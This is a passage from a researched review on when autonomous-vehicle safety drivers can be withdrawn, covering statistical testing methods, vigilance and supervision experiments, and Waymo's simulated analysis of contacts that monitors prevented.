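| Crashes only, with monitors who miss one in five | 6 million |
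| Crashes only, with monitors who miss one in 50 | 60 million |

Counting the failures that monitors catch takes by far the fewest resources of any method, but someone must then judge, often with counterfactual simulation, which takeovers prevented a crash. If another driver swerves to avoid a failing car, the failure may not appear in any record.

An operator might try to reduce the test miles needed by measuring λ and p separately and multiplying them. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, examined this shortcut in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions at different stages of training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, first alone and then with a separate program that measured distances by laser and braked to avoid collisions.

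In the lightest traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometer when it drove alone, and the fifth version 0.29 times. But the braking program prevented 76% of the second version's crashes and only 57% of the fifth's. With the program on, the fifth version therefore crashed slightly more often than the second, 0.125 times per kilometer compared with 0.120. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove alone, but 18% more often with the program on. An engineer who assumed that the braking program worked as well with the fifth version as with the second would have underestimated the fifth version's crashes by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

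These simulated cars crashed every few kilometers, so the percentages don't apply to a mature vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues offer them only as proof that the effect can occur. Still, the braking program didn't change between versions and its attention couldn't lapse, so it missed more because the remaining errors were harder to correct. A human monitor's p can rise for the same reason.

### What prior evidence is worth

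RAND's 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would fail the test 95 times in 100. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a belief about the car's safety before the test, and Bayes' theorem then updates it with the test result.

The developers in the cost model think it 90% likely that their car fails once in a million miles and 10% likely that it fails once in 10,000. The car would have about a 14% chance of driving 20,000 miles without a failure at the worse rate, and a 98% chance at the better rate. After 20,000 failure-free miles, the probability of the worse rate therefore drops from 10% to 1.5%, which is just enough to bring the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, below one failure in 400,000 miles.

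This is a sixtieth of the mileage that RAND's formula requires. The reduction depends on the developers' indefensible assumption that the car's failure rate cannot lie between the two rates. One failure in 100,000 miles lies between them, and a car with that rate would pass the same test 82% of the time.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues use, avoids such hidden assumptions. An assessor states only the probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal, a rate of ε or lower. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the least favorable one. Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favorable prior contains just two rates. If no event has occurred, one is ε itself and the other lies just above r, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. A good car could not be worse than ε and a bad car could not be better than r, so a clean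 record distinguishes between these two as poorly as possible. The mileage needed for a probability c that the car is better than r is then approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (r − ε)

In their example, r is the human death rate and the goal is a car 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, more than RAND requires, because the evidence has to raise that confidence to 95%, while RAND's test does not use prior confidence. By the formula, the two methods require the same mileage when prior confidence is about 49%.

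The required mileage also depends heavily on the prior, and at 95% prior confidence it is zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that the problem of justifying a strong enough prior is unsolved. For a robotaxi that has never driven on a public road, a 90% belief that it is 100 times safer than human drivers would be very hard to defend. No amount of clean driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor's statement does not specify how far below ε the rate might be.

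A death can remove much of the benefit of prior confidence. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With no deaths, the formula gives 186 million miles. After one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion, compared with 1.15 billion for someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely. In the least favorable prior after a death, good cars have only one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Under that prior, a single death would almost prove that this car isn't one of the good ones.

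The method is much more practical for testing whether a car meets a threshold for withdrawing monitors than for establishing its death rate. If an operator is 90% confident that its car fails less than once in 4 million miles, it needs about 330,000 failure-free miles to show that the failure rate is below one in 400,000 miles. That is 870,000 fewer miles than RAND's formula requires, and saves $1.7 million in monitors' wages. If the operator is only 10% confident, it needs 2.3 million failure-free miles.

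### Bootstrapping from one step to the next

An operator planning its next three months needs a good chance of getting through them without a mishap, not a prediction of how its cars will perform over the next billion miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) builds a method around this more modest goal. A small fleet runs for a while, and if it has no mishaps, its record justifies a larger amount of driving. If that driving is also free of mishaps, it justifies more.

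The calculation starts with F, the probability that the driving system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If it does have faults, nobody knows how often they cause trouble, so let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the driving done so far without a mishap. The operator now wants to drive k times as far again. The chance of no mishap on the way is at least the smallest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of

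(F + (1 − F)x^(k+1)) / (F + (1 − F)x)

The numerator is the chance that past and future are both clean, and the denominator is the chance of a clean past. As before, taking the smallest value means using the least favorable prior. The result depends on past mileage only through the ratio k.

With F = 0.92 and k = 5, the least favorable x is about 0.69. A faulty car of that kind has a 69% chance of surviving the first million miles but only a 16% chance of surviving the next 5 million. The formula gives 0.95. After a million clean miles, then, the operator can be 95% confident of 5 million more. Longer steps require a stronger prior:

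| Next step, as a multiple of past mileage | F needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

For very long steps, the operator must already be as confident at the start as it wants to be at the end.

A clean record justifies a shorter period of further operation if the fleet is growing. If the fleet stays the same size and k is 5, two clean months justify ten more. If the fleet grows by the same number of cars every month, its total mileage rises with the square of time. It then reaches six times the mileage in √6, or 2.45, times as long, so a clean year justifies another 1.45 years. Five clean years would justify another 7.2 years, but only 5.8 if the rate of production doubled after those five years.

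A high F is plausible for a driverless crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where a simple braking system might be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for cars in ordinary traffic, so for the first months of testing they use confidence in a very low accident rate instead. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that test cars will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometers and wants a 90% chance that each step is free of accidents, which allows k = 3. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 car-months, and the testers can plan 39 more, or 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 car-months if each car drives 10,000 kilometers a month.

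The theorem also assumes that trips are independent and that neither the car nor its surroundings change, so a summer without mishaps is poor evidence of safety in winter. One mishap caused by the system reduces F to zero, and the method cannot restore confidence afterwards. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but a mass-market car will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

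In his *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman objected to any bootstrapping on public roads, arguing that it exposes road users to undue risk, both when developers rely on test mileage alone and when they start from a system that is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in phased software updates. He suggested that it might be better to bootstrap on the safety case, which is the structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough.

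Small steps can add up to a large risk. Suppose a developer believes there is a 50% chance that its car has no dangerous faults. At 95% confidence, each step may add 20% to past mileage, so 13 steps increase the total about tenfold. Each step has at least a 95% chance of passing without a mishap when the developer approves it. But if the developer applies the formula to the whole expansion at the outset, the formula guarantees only about a 60% chance of no mishap. The theorem still holds, but whoever approves the program should limit the total risk as well as the risk of each step.

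Bootstrapping is easier to defend while monitors are on board, because they prevent some of the harm if the prior is too optimistic. But a clean supervised record justifies only more supervised driving, because removing the monitors changes the system, and at first there is no record of how it drives without them.

### Scheduling the next batch of tests

Bootstrapping limits the risk of the next step but doesn't weigh that risk against the evidence the step might provide. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, treat this trade-off as a scheduling problem. Each quarter, a manufacturer chooses how many fixed-length test drives to run. It aims to reach, for example, a 95% probability that hazardous events occur less often than a reference rate, which a regulator might set.

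The model represents the manufacturer's belief about the event rate as a Gamma distribution. This is a curve over positive numbers with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. After k events in n tests, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n. Without prior evidence, α is K, the number of events so far, and β is N, the number of tests so far. Prior evidence, such as simulation results, counts as extra events and tests.

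The manufacturer earns a reward η, between 0 and 1, when it reaches the required probability, and incurs a penalty of 1 − η for every hazardous event. With η = 0.9, the reward equals the penalty for nine events. Morton and colleagues solve the problem by dynamic programming, working backward from the last quarter. For every possible record of K events in N tests, they find the number of tests to run in that quarter that gives the best expected result. They repeat this for each earlier quarter, adding the value of the records that each choice could lead to. This gives them a recommended number of tests for every record in every quarter.

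For a single quarter, they also derive a simple upper limit. At the observed rate, n tests produce about nK/N events and an expected penalty of (1 − η)nK/N. The reward can't exceed η, so testing is worthwhile only if

n ≤ (η / (1 − η)) × (N / K)

After 2 events in 40 tests, with η = 0.9, the next batch can't usefully exceed 9 × 20 = 180 tests, and the best batch may be much smaller. If the reference rate is one event in 10 tests, the record so far gives a 91% probability that the true rate is lower. Eight more tests without an event would raise it to 95%, and the chance of that happening is about two in three. A batch of eight is better than a batch of 23. The larger batch could include one event and still succeed, but its chance of success is hardly better, and it would produce almost three times as many events on average.

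A manufacturer that looks only one quarter ahead should stop testing if its observed event rate is above the reference rate. Continuing would be justified only if success were worth at least 1,800 hazardous events with a 95% target, or more than 25,000 with a 99% target. A manufacturer with several quarters left may be right to continue despite a poor record, especially if it has run few tests, expects the system to improve, or has strong outside evidence that the record was bad luck. In the version of the model without expected improvement or prior evidence, it was never optimal to continue with a rate above the reference.

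The model recommends the largest batches when the observed rate is low but the manufacturer has run too few tests to prove it. If the manufacturer gives more weight to future quarters, the model recommends smaller first batches but recommends testing in more cases. In one set of calculations, Morton and colleagues raised the weight on future quarters from half that of the current quarter to equal weight. The average first-quarter batch shrank from 3.2 tests to 2.2, while the share of records that justified any testing rose from 9% to 13%.

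The model leaves out the cost of running a test, which during the supervised period includes the monitor's wages. If the wages for one test equal the expected penalty for hazardous events in that test, the limit in the example falls from 180 tests to 90. The model also doesn't account for the monitor's effect on safety. If an operator counts only crashes as hazardous events, the resulting schedule shows when the car and monitor together are safe enough. To plan when to withdraw the monitor, the operator also has to count the failures that monitors caught.

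### Software updates and missing details

The basic versions of all these calculations assume that the driving system stays the same throughout the supervised period. But developers update the software during that time, and each update can change λ, p or both. If every significant update reset the count to zero, a fleet that needed 75 days of clean driving and received new software every month would never finish.

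One response is to extrapolate the trend. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight models of software improvement to the 528 disengagements that Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported in California over 51 months. The models' forecasts disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic until the researchers used past errors to correct them. The corrected models gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers warn against using such a forecast to decide whether a car is safe. The latest update may have made the car much worse, and the forecast won't reflect this until the next failure.

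Another response is to argue that the update did no harm. If engineers are certain of this, which they rarely are, they can count the old version's miles toward the new one, and the resulting estimate will, if anything, be too cautious. Suppose the old version has a 95% probability of failing less than once in 400,000 miles, and engineers are 90% sure that an update didn't make it worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the new version meets the threshold with a probability of at least 85%. After five such updates with no further driving, that minimum falls to 45%.

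Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to handle this uncertainty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change, and treats a move to another country like a major software update. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), a 2022 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini extends this work by deriving claims about the changed car from safe operation before the change, under assumptions that the change was an improvement. Such assumptions can fail for the combined system. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the fifth driver was better than the second when each drove alone, but it made the combined system less safe. Evidence that the software drives better is therefore not enough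 to show that car and monitor together are at least as safe as before during the supervised period.

Salako and Muhammad study a different weakness in the logs, which often record that something failed but not how. Their example is a program that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard. In the example, an assessor is 90% confident, before seeing any data, that the program makes fewer than about one error in 9 billion decisions.

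Leaving error types out of the log makes no difference until the program makes an error, but then it can make an enormous one. Suppose the program makes 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Restoring the assessor's confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't record the error's type, and about 10 trillion if it does, assuming the assessor can put a minimum on the rate of each type of error. Without such a minimum, no amount of clean operation restores confidence, because the assessor can't rule out that a good program would never make this type of error. Ignoring the type was meant to be cautious but made the analysis far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad advise an assessor with incomplete logs to calculate the result for every possible combination of error types and use the lowest.

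The same distinction applies to human monitors. A safety driver can take over unnecessarily, which is an annoyance, or miss a failure, which could cause a crash. A log that counts both only as errors would not show which one happened.

A long error-free record can mislead if the outcomes are not independent, because an unreliable program can run for a very long time without an error if conditions stay easy. Salako and Muhammad show that, once an assessor allows for possible dependence, additional error-free results at first raise the guaranteed level of confidence but eventually lower it toward zero.

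Without extensions, these results apply only until the software is significantly updated or the operating environment changes. An operator that wants to use such evidence to decide when to withdraw monitors may have to freeze the software while it collects the miles. A fleet of 100 cars needs 75 days to test a threshold of one failure in 400,000 miles. Freezing the software for that long is feasible, although monitors must meanwhile guard against faults that engineers already know how to fix. The same fleet would need 47 years to test a threshold equal to the death rate of human driving, and no developer will freeze its software for that long.

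## Experiments on how well people supervise reliable automation

The cost and statistical models both depend on p, the miss probability, which researchers can measure only by having people watch a machine until it fails. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1948, after wartime radar operators had trouble spotting faint signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later one. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it had set in within an hour.

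Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" discusses industrial control rooms and reports no experiment. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so, yet they must take over when conditions are at their worst. She also cited vigilance research to argue that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

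In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested a related problem, complacency, which is the tendency to check a machine too little because it has been working well. Their volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simplified flight simulator while an automated system dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. In a further experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the engine gauges caught nearly all of them. That is encouraging for safety drivers, who also have only one job, but the system in the simulator failed every few minutes, and a gauge is much easier to read than a street.

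### The Volvo test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the most informative driving experiments, which took place on a Swedish test track. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation or worked as test drivers. Each supervised a car that drove itself almost faultlessly for half an hour, following another vehicle at up to 70 kilometers an hour (43 mph). The vehicle in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, and the driver had about three seconds to avoid it. An alert driver could also have glimpsed the obstacle on a bend 14 seconds before reaching it.

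In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told only to supervise a car designed to drive itself for the whole trip. The car braked automatically two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, and by then only one driver had started to steer. Another driver was asleep. During the drive, eleven drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. In the longest lapse, a driver stared at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds.

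The car did not brake for the other 76 drivers, and 21 of them (28%) crashed. All 76 received reminders when they looked away from the road for too long. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on the car's limits. The other 60 had attended a half-hour class, which included an example in which the car failed to detect an obstacle and the driver had to brake or steer around it.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
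|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road and hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road and hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

All five drivers who crashed after reading the manual were looking straight ahead throughout the last five seconds. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go around the bag. Among the 16 who crashed after the class, 11 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. Across both groups, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so the outcome may have influenced their answers, but the interviews also suggest that many drivers saw the obstacle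 and waited for the car to deal with it.

Looking away was still associated with crashing. In the group that took the class, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced off the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. A monitor can therefore fail to act because they didn't see the problem or because they saw it and expected the car to cope, and a remedy for one of these may not help with the other.

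*Automation Expectation Mismatch* has no group that drove manually, so it can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle while driving themselves. In a simulator study that did include a manual group, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising the automation took their first useful action later, and closer to a collision, than drivers steering for themselves. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon the two groups first looked at a hazard, possibly due to chance. The supervising drivers, too, seem to have seen the danger in time but acted late.

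Trust of this kind can develop quickly on public roads. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter hidden in the back seat steered a car that participants believed was automated. After a couple of hours, the car swerved to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard, and most participants did not intervene. The swerve was the correct response, but a monitor who has learned to leave the car alone during sudden maneuvers will have trouble recognizing one that goes wrong.

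### What reminders and training changed

The reminders changed where people looked. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers had their eyes on the road 76% of the time without reminders and 93% of the time with them. A third of the drivers without reminders had looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, but nobody did so in the second experiment. Part of the improvement may have come from the more detailed instructions, since the drivers with reminders also knew more about the car's limits.

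It is much less certain whether the reminders prevented crashes. In the experiment without reminders, the car braked by itself, so nobody knows how many of those 30 drivers would have crashed. One was asleep and only one was steering two seconds before impact, so the share could easily have been more than 28%. The experiments therefore show that a substantial risk remains even with reminders and training, but they don't show that these measures have no effect.

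The test of keeping hands on the wheel was fairer, because every driver had taken the same class. Nine of the 30 drivers who received hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who received none. With so few drivers, the result is compatible with anything from the reminders lowering the crash rate by about 16 percentage points to raising it by about 29. Holding the wheel isn't enough to prevent a crash, since seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite the reminders had been holding it.

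Allowing for sampling error alone, the 21 crashes among 76 drivers are consistent with a true miss rate of about 19% to 39%. If an operator pays $2 a mile for monitors and a crash costs $1 million, the withdrawal threshold is one failure in 405,000 miles at the low end of that range and one in 305,000 at the high end. This difference is small compared with the model's other uncertainties, but monitors fail to prevent twice as much harm at the high end as at the low end. An operator can therefore set a reasonable withdrawal threshold with a rough estimate of the miss rate, but needs a much better estimate to know how dangerous its supervised testing is.

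### Keeping the monitor involved in steering

If people respond late because they have stopped driving, keeping them driving might help. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation in a simulator. Under traded control, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel, and then the driver had full control. Under haptic shared control, both applied force to the wheel at once, so the driver could feel where the automation was steering and correct it continuously.

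Each of the 24 participants made eight automated drives of about 103 seconds, overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road while other vehicles approached. On every drive, the car steered toward a motorcycle without warning, as if the system had failed to detect it. The drivers could steer but not brake. The researchers had told them that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

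Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control by 1.33 standard deviations, a very large difference, but the experiment measured reaction time differently in the two conditions. Under shared control, the measurement ended when the driver's force on the wheel first opposed the automation's, and under traded control when the driver gained authority over the steering. A driver already holding the wheel firmly under shared control might register a "reaction" before deciding to do anything. The shortest time to collision with the motorcycle is a better guide to safety, and on that measure the advantage of shared control was only 0.35 standard deviations.

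Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. They regard their findings as preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another. Even so, an operator should hesitate to judge how well monitors supervise by how much in control they feel.

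Shared control is also poorly suited to testing a Level 4 prototype. If the monitor constantly adjusts the steering, the operator learns how the monitor and car drive together but very little about what the car would do alone. Shared control is better suited to driver assistance, where the person is supposed to stay in charge permanently.

### Failures with and without a warning

A monitor who gets a warning has to respond to the failure but doesn't have to detect it. The response times of about 0.83 seconds in *Autonomous Vehicles* come from 652 system failures in which an alert prompted a trained test driver to take over. At Mercedes-Benz the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, larger than the company's average response time, so some responses must have taken several times as long as the typical one.

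People respond much worse to silent failures, even when they have plenty of time. Fifteen minutes into the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted slowly into the next lane and stayed there for eight to 18 seconds unless the driver corrected it. Six of the 16 drivers never did. Slow reflexes can't explain this, because a person who expects to be needed can turn a steering wheel in far less than eight seconds.

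Outcomes were still worse in the silent failures described earlier, where more than half the participants left their lane or crashed. Together with the 28% at Volvo, these results show that a miss probability of a quarter or more is common among ordinary drivers facing a silent failure. We can't average the results into one value of p, because the studies differ in the time available and the definition of failure. Subtracting one result from another also doesn't give the value of a warning.

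Operators should therefore use at least two values of p, one for failures that the system detects itself and one for silent failures, such as misread pedestrians and undetected motorcycles. Monitors respond quickly to the first kind, provided they notice the alert. As engineers improve a system's ability to detect its own faults, the overall p may fall even though monitors are no better at catching the errors that remain silent.

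### Long sessions, cameras and second monitors

In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not worked on its self-driving system use it on freeways for weeks, after two hours of training. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that cameras in the cars recorded employees using their phones and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some fell asleep. They did this even though they knew that the system was experimental and that the company was filming them. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point.

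The company found incautious behavior in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and in 66% of those longer than 30. Longer sessions offer more opportunities for a lapse, but if lapses happened at a constant rate, the long sessions would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to explain the whole difference. Unless they did, people became more careless as the drive went on. These rates measure bad behavior rather than missed failures, so they don't give a value for p. Google's successor Waymo cites the trial as one reason it turned to cars that need no human driver, so it has some interest in the conclusion. However, employees fell asleep at the wheel, which is hard to interpret as anything but poor supervision.

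The results raise doubts about common limits on shifts. The industry baseline of 15 minutes' rest in every two hours would allow a monitor to watch the road for an hour and three-quarters without a break. In both Mackworth's test and Google's trial, performance was much worse after half an hour. Swapping the driver and the second operator every 30 minutes would be a simple precaution, although none of these experiments measured how much it would reduce p.

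Waymo's framework for its own paid monitors has 20 countermeasures, grouped under continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time checks of vigilance, supplemental engagement and adaptive scheduling. Favaro, who led the company's research on safety practices, told Axios for *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that cameras watching the driver can help but are not enough on their own.

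The Volvo results suggest how much a camera could help. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes the signals that camera systems use, including head position, blinking, eyelid closure time and gaze direction. These systems should catch the sleeping and phone use that Google recorded, but they can't detect whether a person who is looking at an obstacle intends to do anything about it. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after Volvo's class, about six had glanced away in the last five seconds. If a better camera had kept all six looking ahead, and all six had then avoided the obstacle, ten of the 60 drivers would still have crashed. The miss rate would have fallen from 27% to 17%, which is a large benefit for the price of a camera but still leaves a high miss rate.

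A second monitor might do more, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) studied whether a conversational computer program could counter fatigue from having nothing to do. Participants sat idle in an automated car for seven three-minute laps of a dull circuit. The researchers forbade them to talk to the safety driver because conversation could have affected their fatigue. A colleague in the next seat could plausibly keep a monitor more alert, but the study did not measure that effect.

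If two monitors each missed 28% of failures independently, both would miss about 8% of them. But their misses are unlikely to be independent, because two people who have watched the same car behave well for months will probably both believe it can handle the next obstacle. The share of failures that both miss is therefore probably higher than 8%, even when the second operator has time to give a warning.

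### Whether monitors miss more as failures become rarer

All of this research is consistent with Koopman and Osyk's model, in which p rises as a system improves, but very little of it tests the model directly. A direct test would give similar people the same failure after different amounts of trouble-free driving, or at different average intervals, and count how many people missed it. The flight simulator experiment of 1993 came close, but its striking result concerned steady versus changing reliability, not frequent versus rare failures. Victor and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work, which found that people recover less well from failures when more of the task is automated. But how much of the task is automated is a separate variable from how often the system fails, since a highly automated system can still fail often.

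In the second Volvo experiment, drivers had already experienced the lane drift when they met the garbage bag, and 31% crashed. In the third, the car had made no such error before the bag appeared, and 27% crashed. Experiencing a different kind of failure seems not to have made drivers noticeably more careful 15 minutes later. But the groups were small, and the drivers in the third experiment had better training, which could have hidden a benefit of having seen the car fail.

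The drivers in George and colleagues' experiment faced a failure on every drive, or about one per mile. That frequency never changed, so the experiment can't show the effect of failure frequency.

The California data cover a far wider range of failure rates. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, almost 900 times Google's rate of about 1.1, yet the two companies' test drivers had practically identical average response times. This is limited evidence against the claim that rare failures make monitors worse, because all these failures came with an alert, and the claim is most plausible for failures that a monitor has to notice unaided. The figures also cover only response times and don't show what share of failures the monitors missed.

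Within each company, response times rose slightly as total mileage grew. The correlations were 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 at Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. *Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the rise to growing trust. It also finds that drivers took over on their own initiative more often in months when the automation failed more often (a correlation of 0.73), and again proposes trust as the reason. A simpler explanation is that worse software or harder roads led to both more failures and more voluntary takeovers.

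The experiments thus support two parts of the argument, that people watch less carefully when automation works well and that they are bad at catching its first silent failure. Nobody has measured how p changes between one failure in 1,000 miles and one in 100,000. The half-hour drive at Volvo covered roughly 20 miles. The car seemed highly reliable to the participants, but a prototype that failed dangerously every 20 miles would be at a very early stage of development. Most of the damage to attention may happen within those first 20 miles, in which case p would be high from the start and would not rise much further. An operator that assumes p is low early in testing because failures are still frequent should check that assumption too.

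### From volunteers to professional monitors

Volunteers on a test track may do worse than paid monitors. Some of Volvo's participants said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. A safety driver on a city street can't assume that a collision would be harmless. Test drivers also receive more training. The ones in the California trials had practiced on closed courses with simulated rain and other hazards, and had instructions to take over as often as they felt necessary.

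In other respects the experiments make people look like better monitors than they would be on the job. The Volvo drivers were fresh, had experimenters in the car, were asked every few minutes how sleepy they were, and had only half an hour to become complacent. By contrast, 22 of the 26 safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had done the job for at least a year, and many had previously driven taxis or worked for ride services. Long experience might help monitors recognize the situations the car handles badly, or lead them to expect that nothing will go wrong. Google's employees became careless within two weeks. Professional monitors can be inattentive too, as in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the operator had been looking at a phone.

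Researchers using simulators also have to make something go wrong within an hour or two, because they can't pay hundreds of people to watch uneventful roads for six months. So the conditions under which a mature prototype needs supervision are the hardest to reproduce in experiments.

Operators are better placed to do this than universities because their monitors already spend months on the road. An operator could bring monitors to a closed course at the end of an ordinary shift and stage a silent failure, with an automatic brake as a backup. If 14 monitors each faced one such failure and none missed it, the operator could be 95% confident that p was below 20% for failures of that kind. Showing that p was below 2% would take 149 monitors without a miss. Each monitor can be surprised only once, so a small company would soon run out of people to test. Going to a closed course may also make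 monitors more alert, in which case the results would overstate how well they perform in traffic.

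## Crash and intervention records of fleets with monitors on board

Unlike the experiments, fleets that test in ordinary traffic have professional monitors, months of driving and failures that nobody staged. But their crash records leave out the crashes that monitors prevented. Waymo used counterfactual simulation to estimate what its monitors prevented during its 2019 driving around Phoenix, Arizona.

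Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles with a safety driver and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. The cars had 20 real contacts. In another 27 cases the safety driver took over, and simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have touched something. The researchers list 18 of these 47 events as actual and 29 as simulated, because they classified two of the real contacts by their simulated outcome. Those two followed a takeover and would have been worse without it.

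In one of the real contacts, another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind. The other 46 events involved cars with a monitor on board, and the monitors prevented 27 of them, or 59%. That works out to one prevented contact per 226,000 miles and one actual contact per 321,000 miles. Waymo estimates that without monitors, the same cars would have had a contact about every 133,000 miles.

The driverless miles add almost no evidence on this. At that estimated rate, 65,000 miles would produce half a contact on average, so the one contact that occurred is unsurprising. The researchers also extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that contact.

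### How the simulation works

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a crosswalk with another vehicle behind it and begins to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The monitor sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. Engineers then want to know whether the vehicle behind would have hit the car if the monitor had not taken over.

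They give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. The simulator runs the version of the driving software the car was using that day and calculates the path the car would have taken if the human had not taken over. In this example, the simulated car slows down much more than the real one did.

Next, the engineers compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the simulated car never overlaps with anyone, they conclude that the takeover did not prevent any contact. Here, the recorded vehicle behind drives straight through the simulated car, because its real driver had no reason to brake. The engineers therefore replace that recording with a model of how a person would react. After a delay, the modeled driver notices the car slowing and brakes or swerves as hard as a human plausibly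 would.

If the two vehicles still touch, the engineers count a simulated contact. They estimate its severity from the object, the speed and the angle of impact, using methods based on national crash databases. They don't model a second collision.

The result depends on the software version. Waymo could have replayed the 2019 takeovers with its 2020 software, but engineers had used those takeovers to improve that software, so it would probably have done better on them than on new situations.

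### Which contacts the monitors could prevent

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Most of the contacts that monitors did not prevent were other vehicles hitting a Waymo car from behind. Fifteen of the 16 rear-end events had a monitor on board, and the monitors prevented at most two. A monitor in a car stopped at a red light can do little about the driver behind. In the 31 other events, the monitors prevented 25 to 27 contacts, or at least 80%, depending on where the two reclassified contacts belong. The average prevention rate across all event types therefore depends heavily on how often other drivers hit the fleet's cars from behind.

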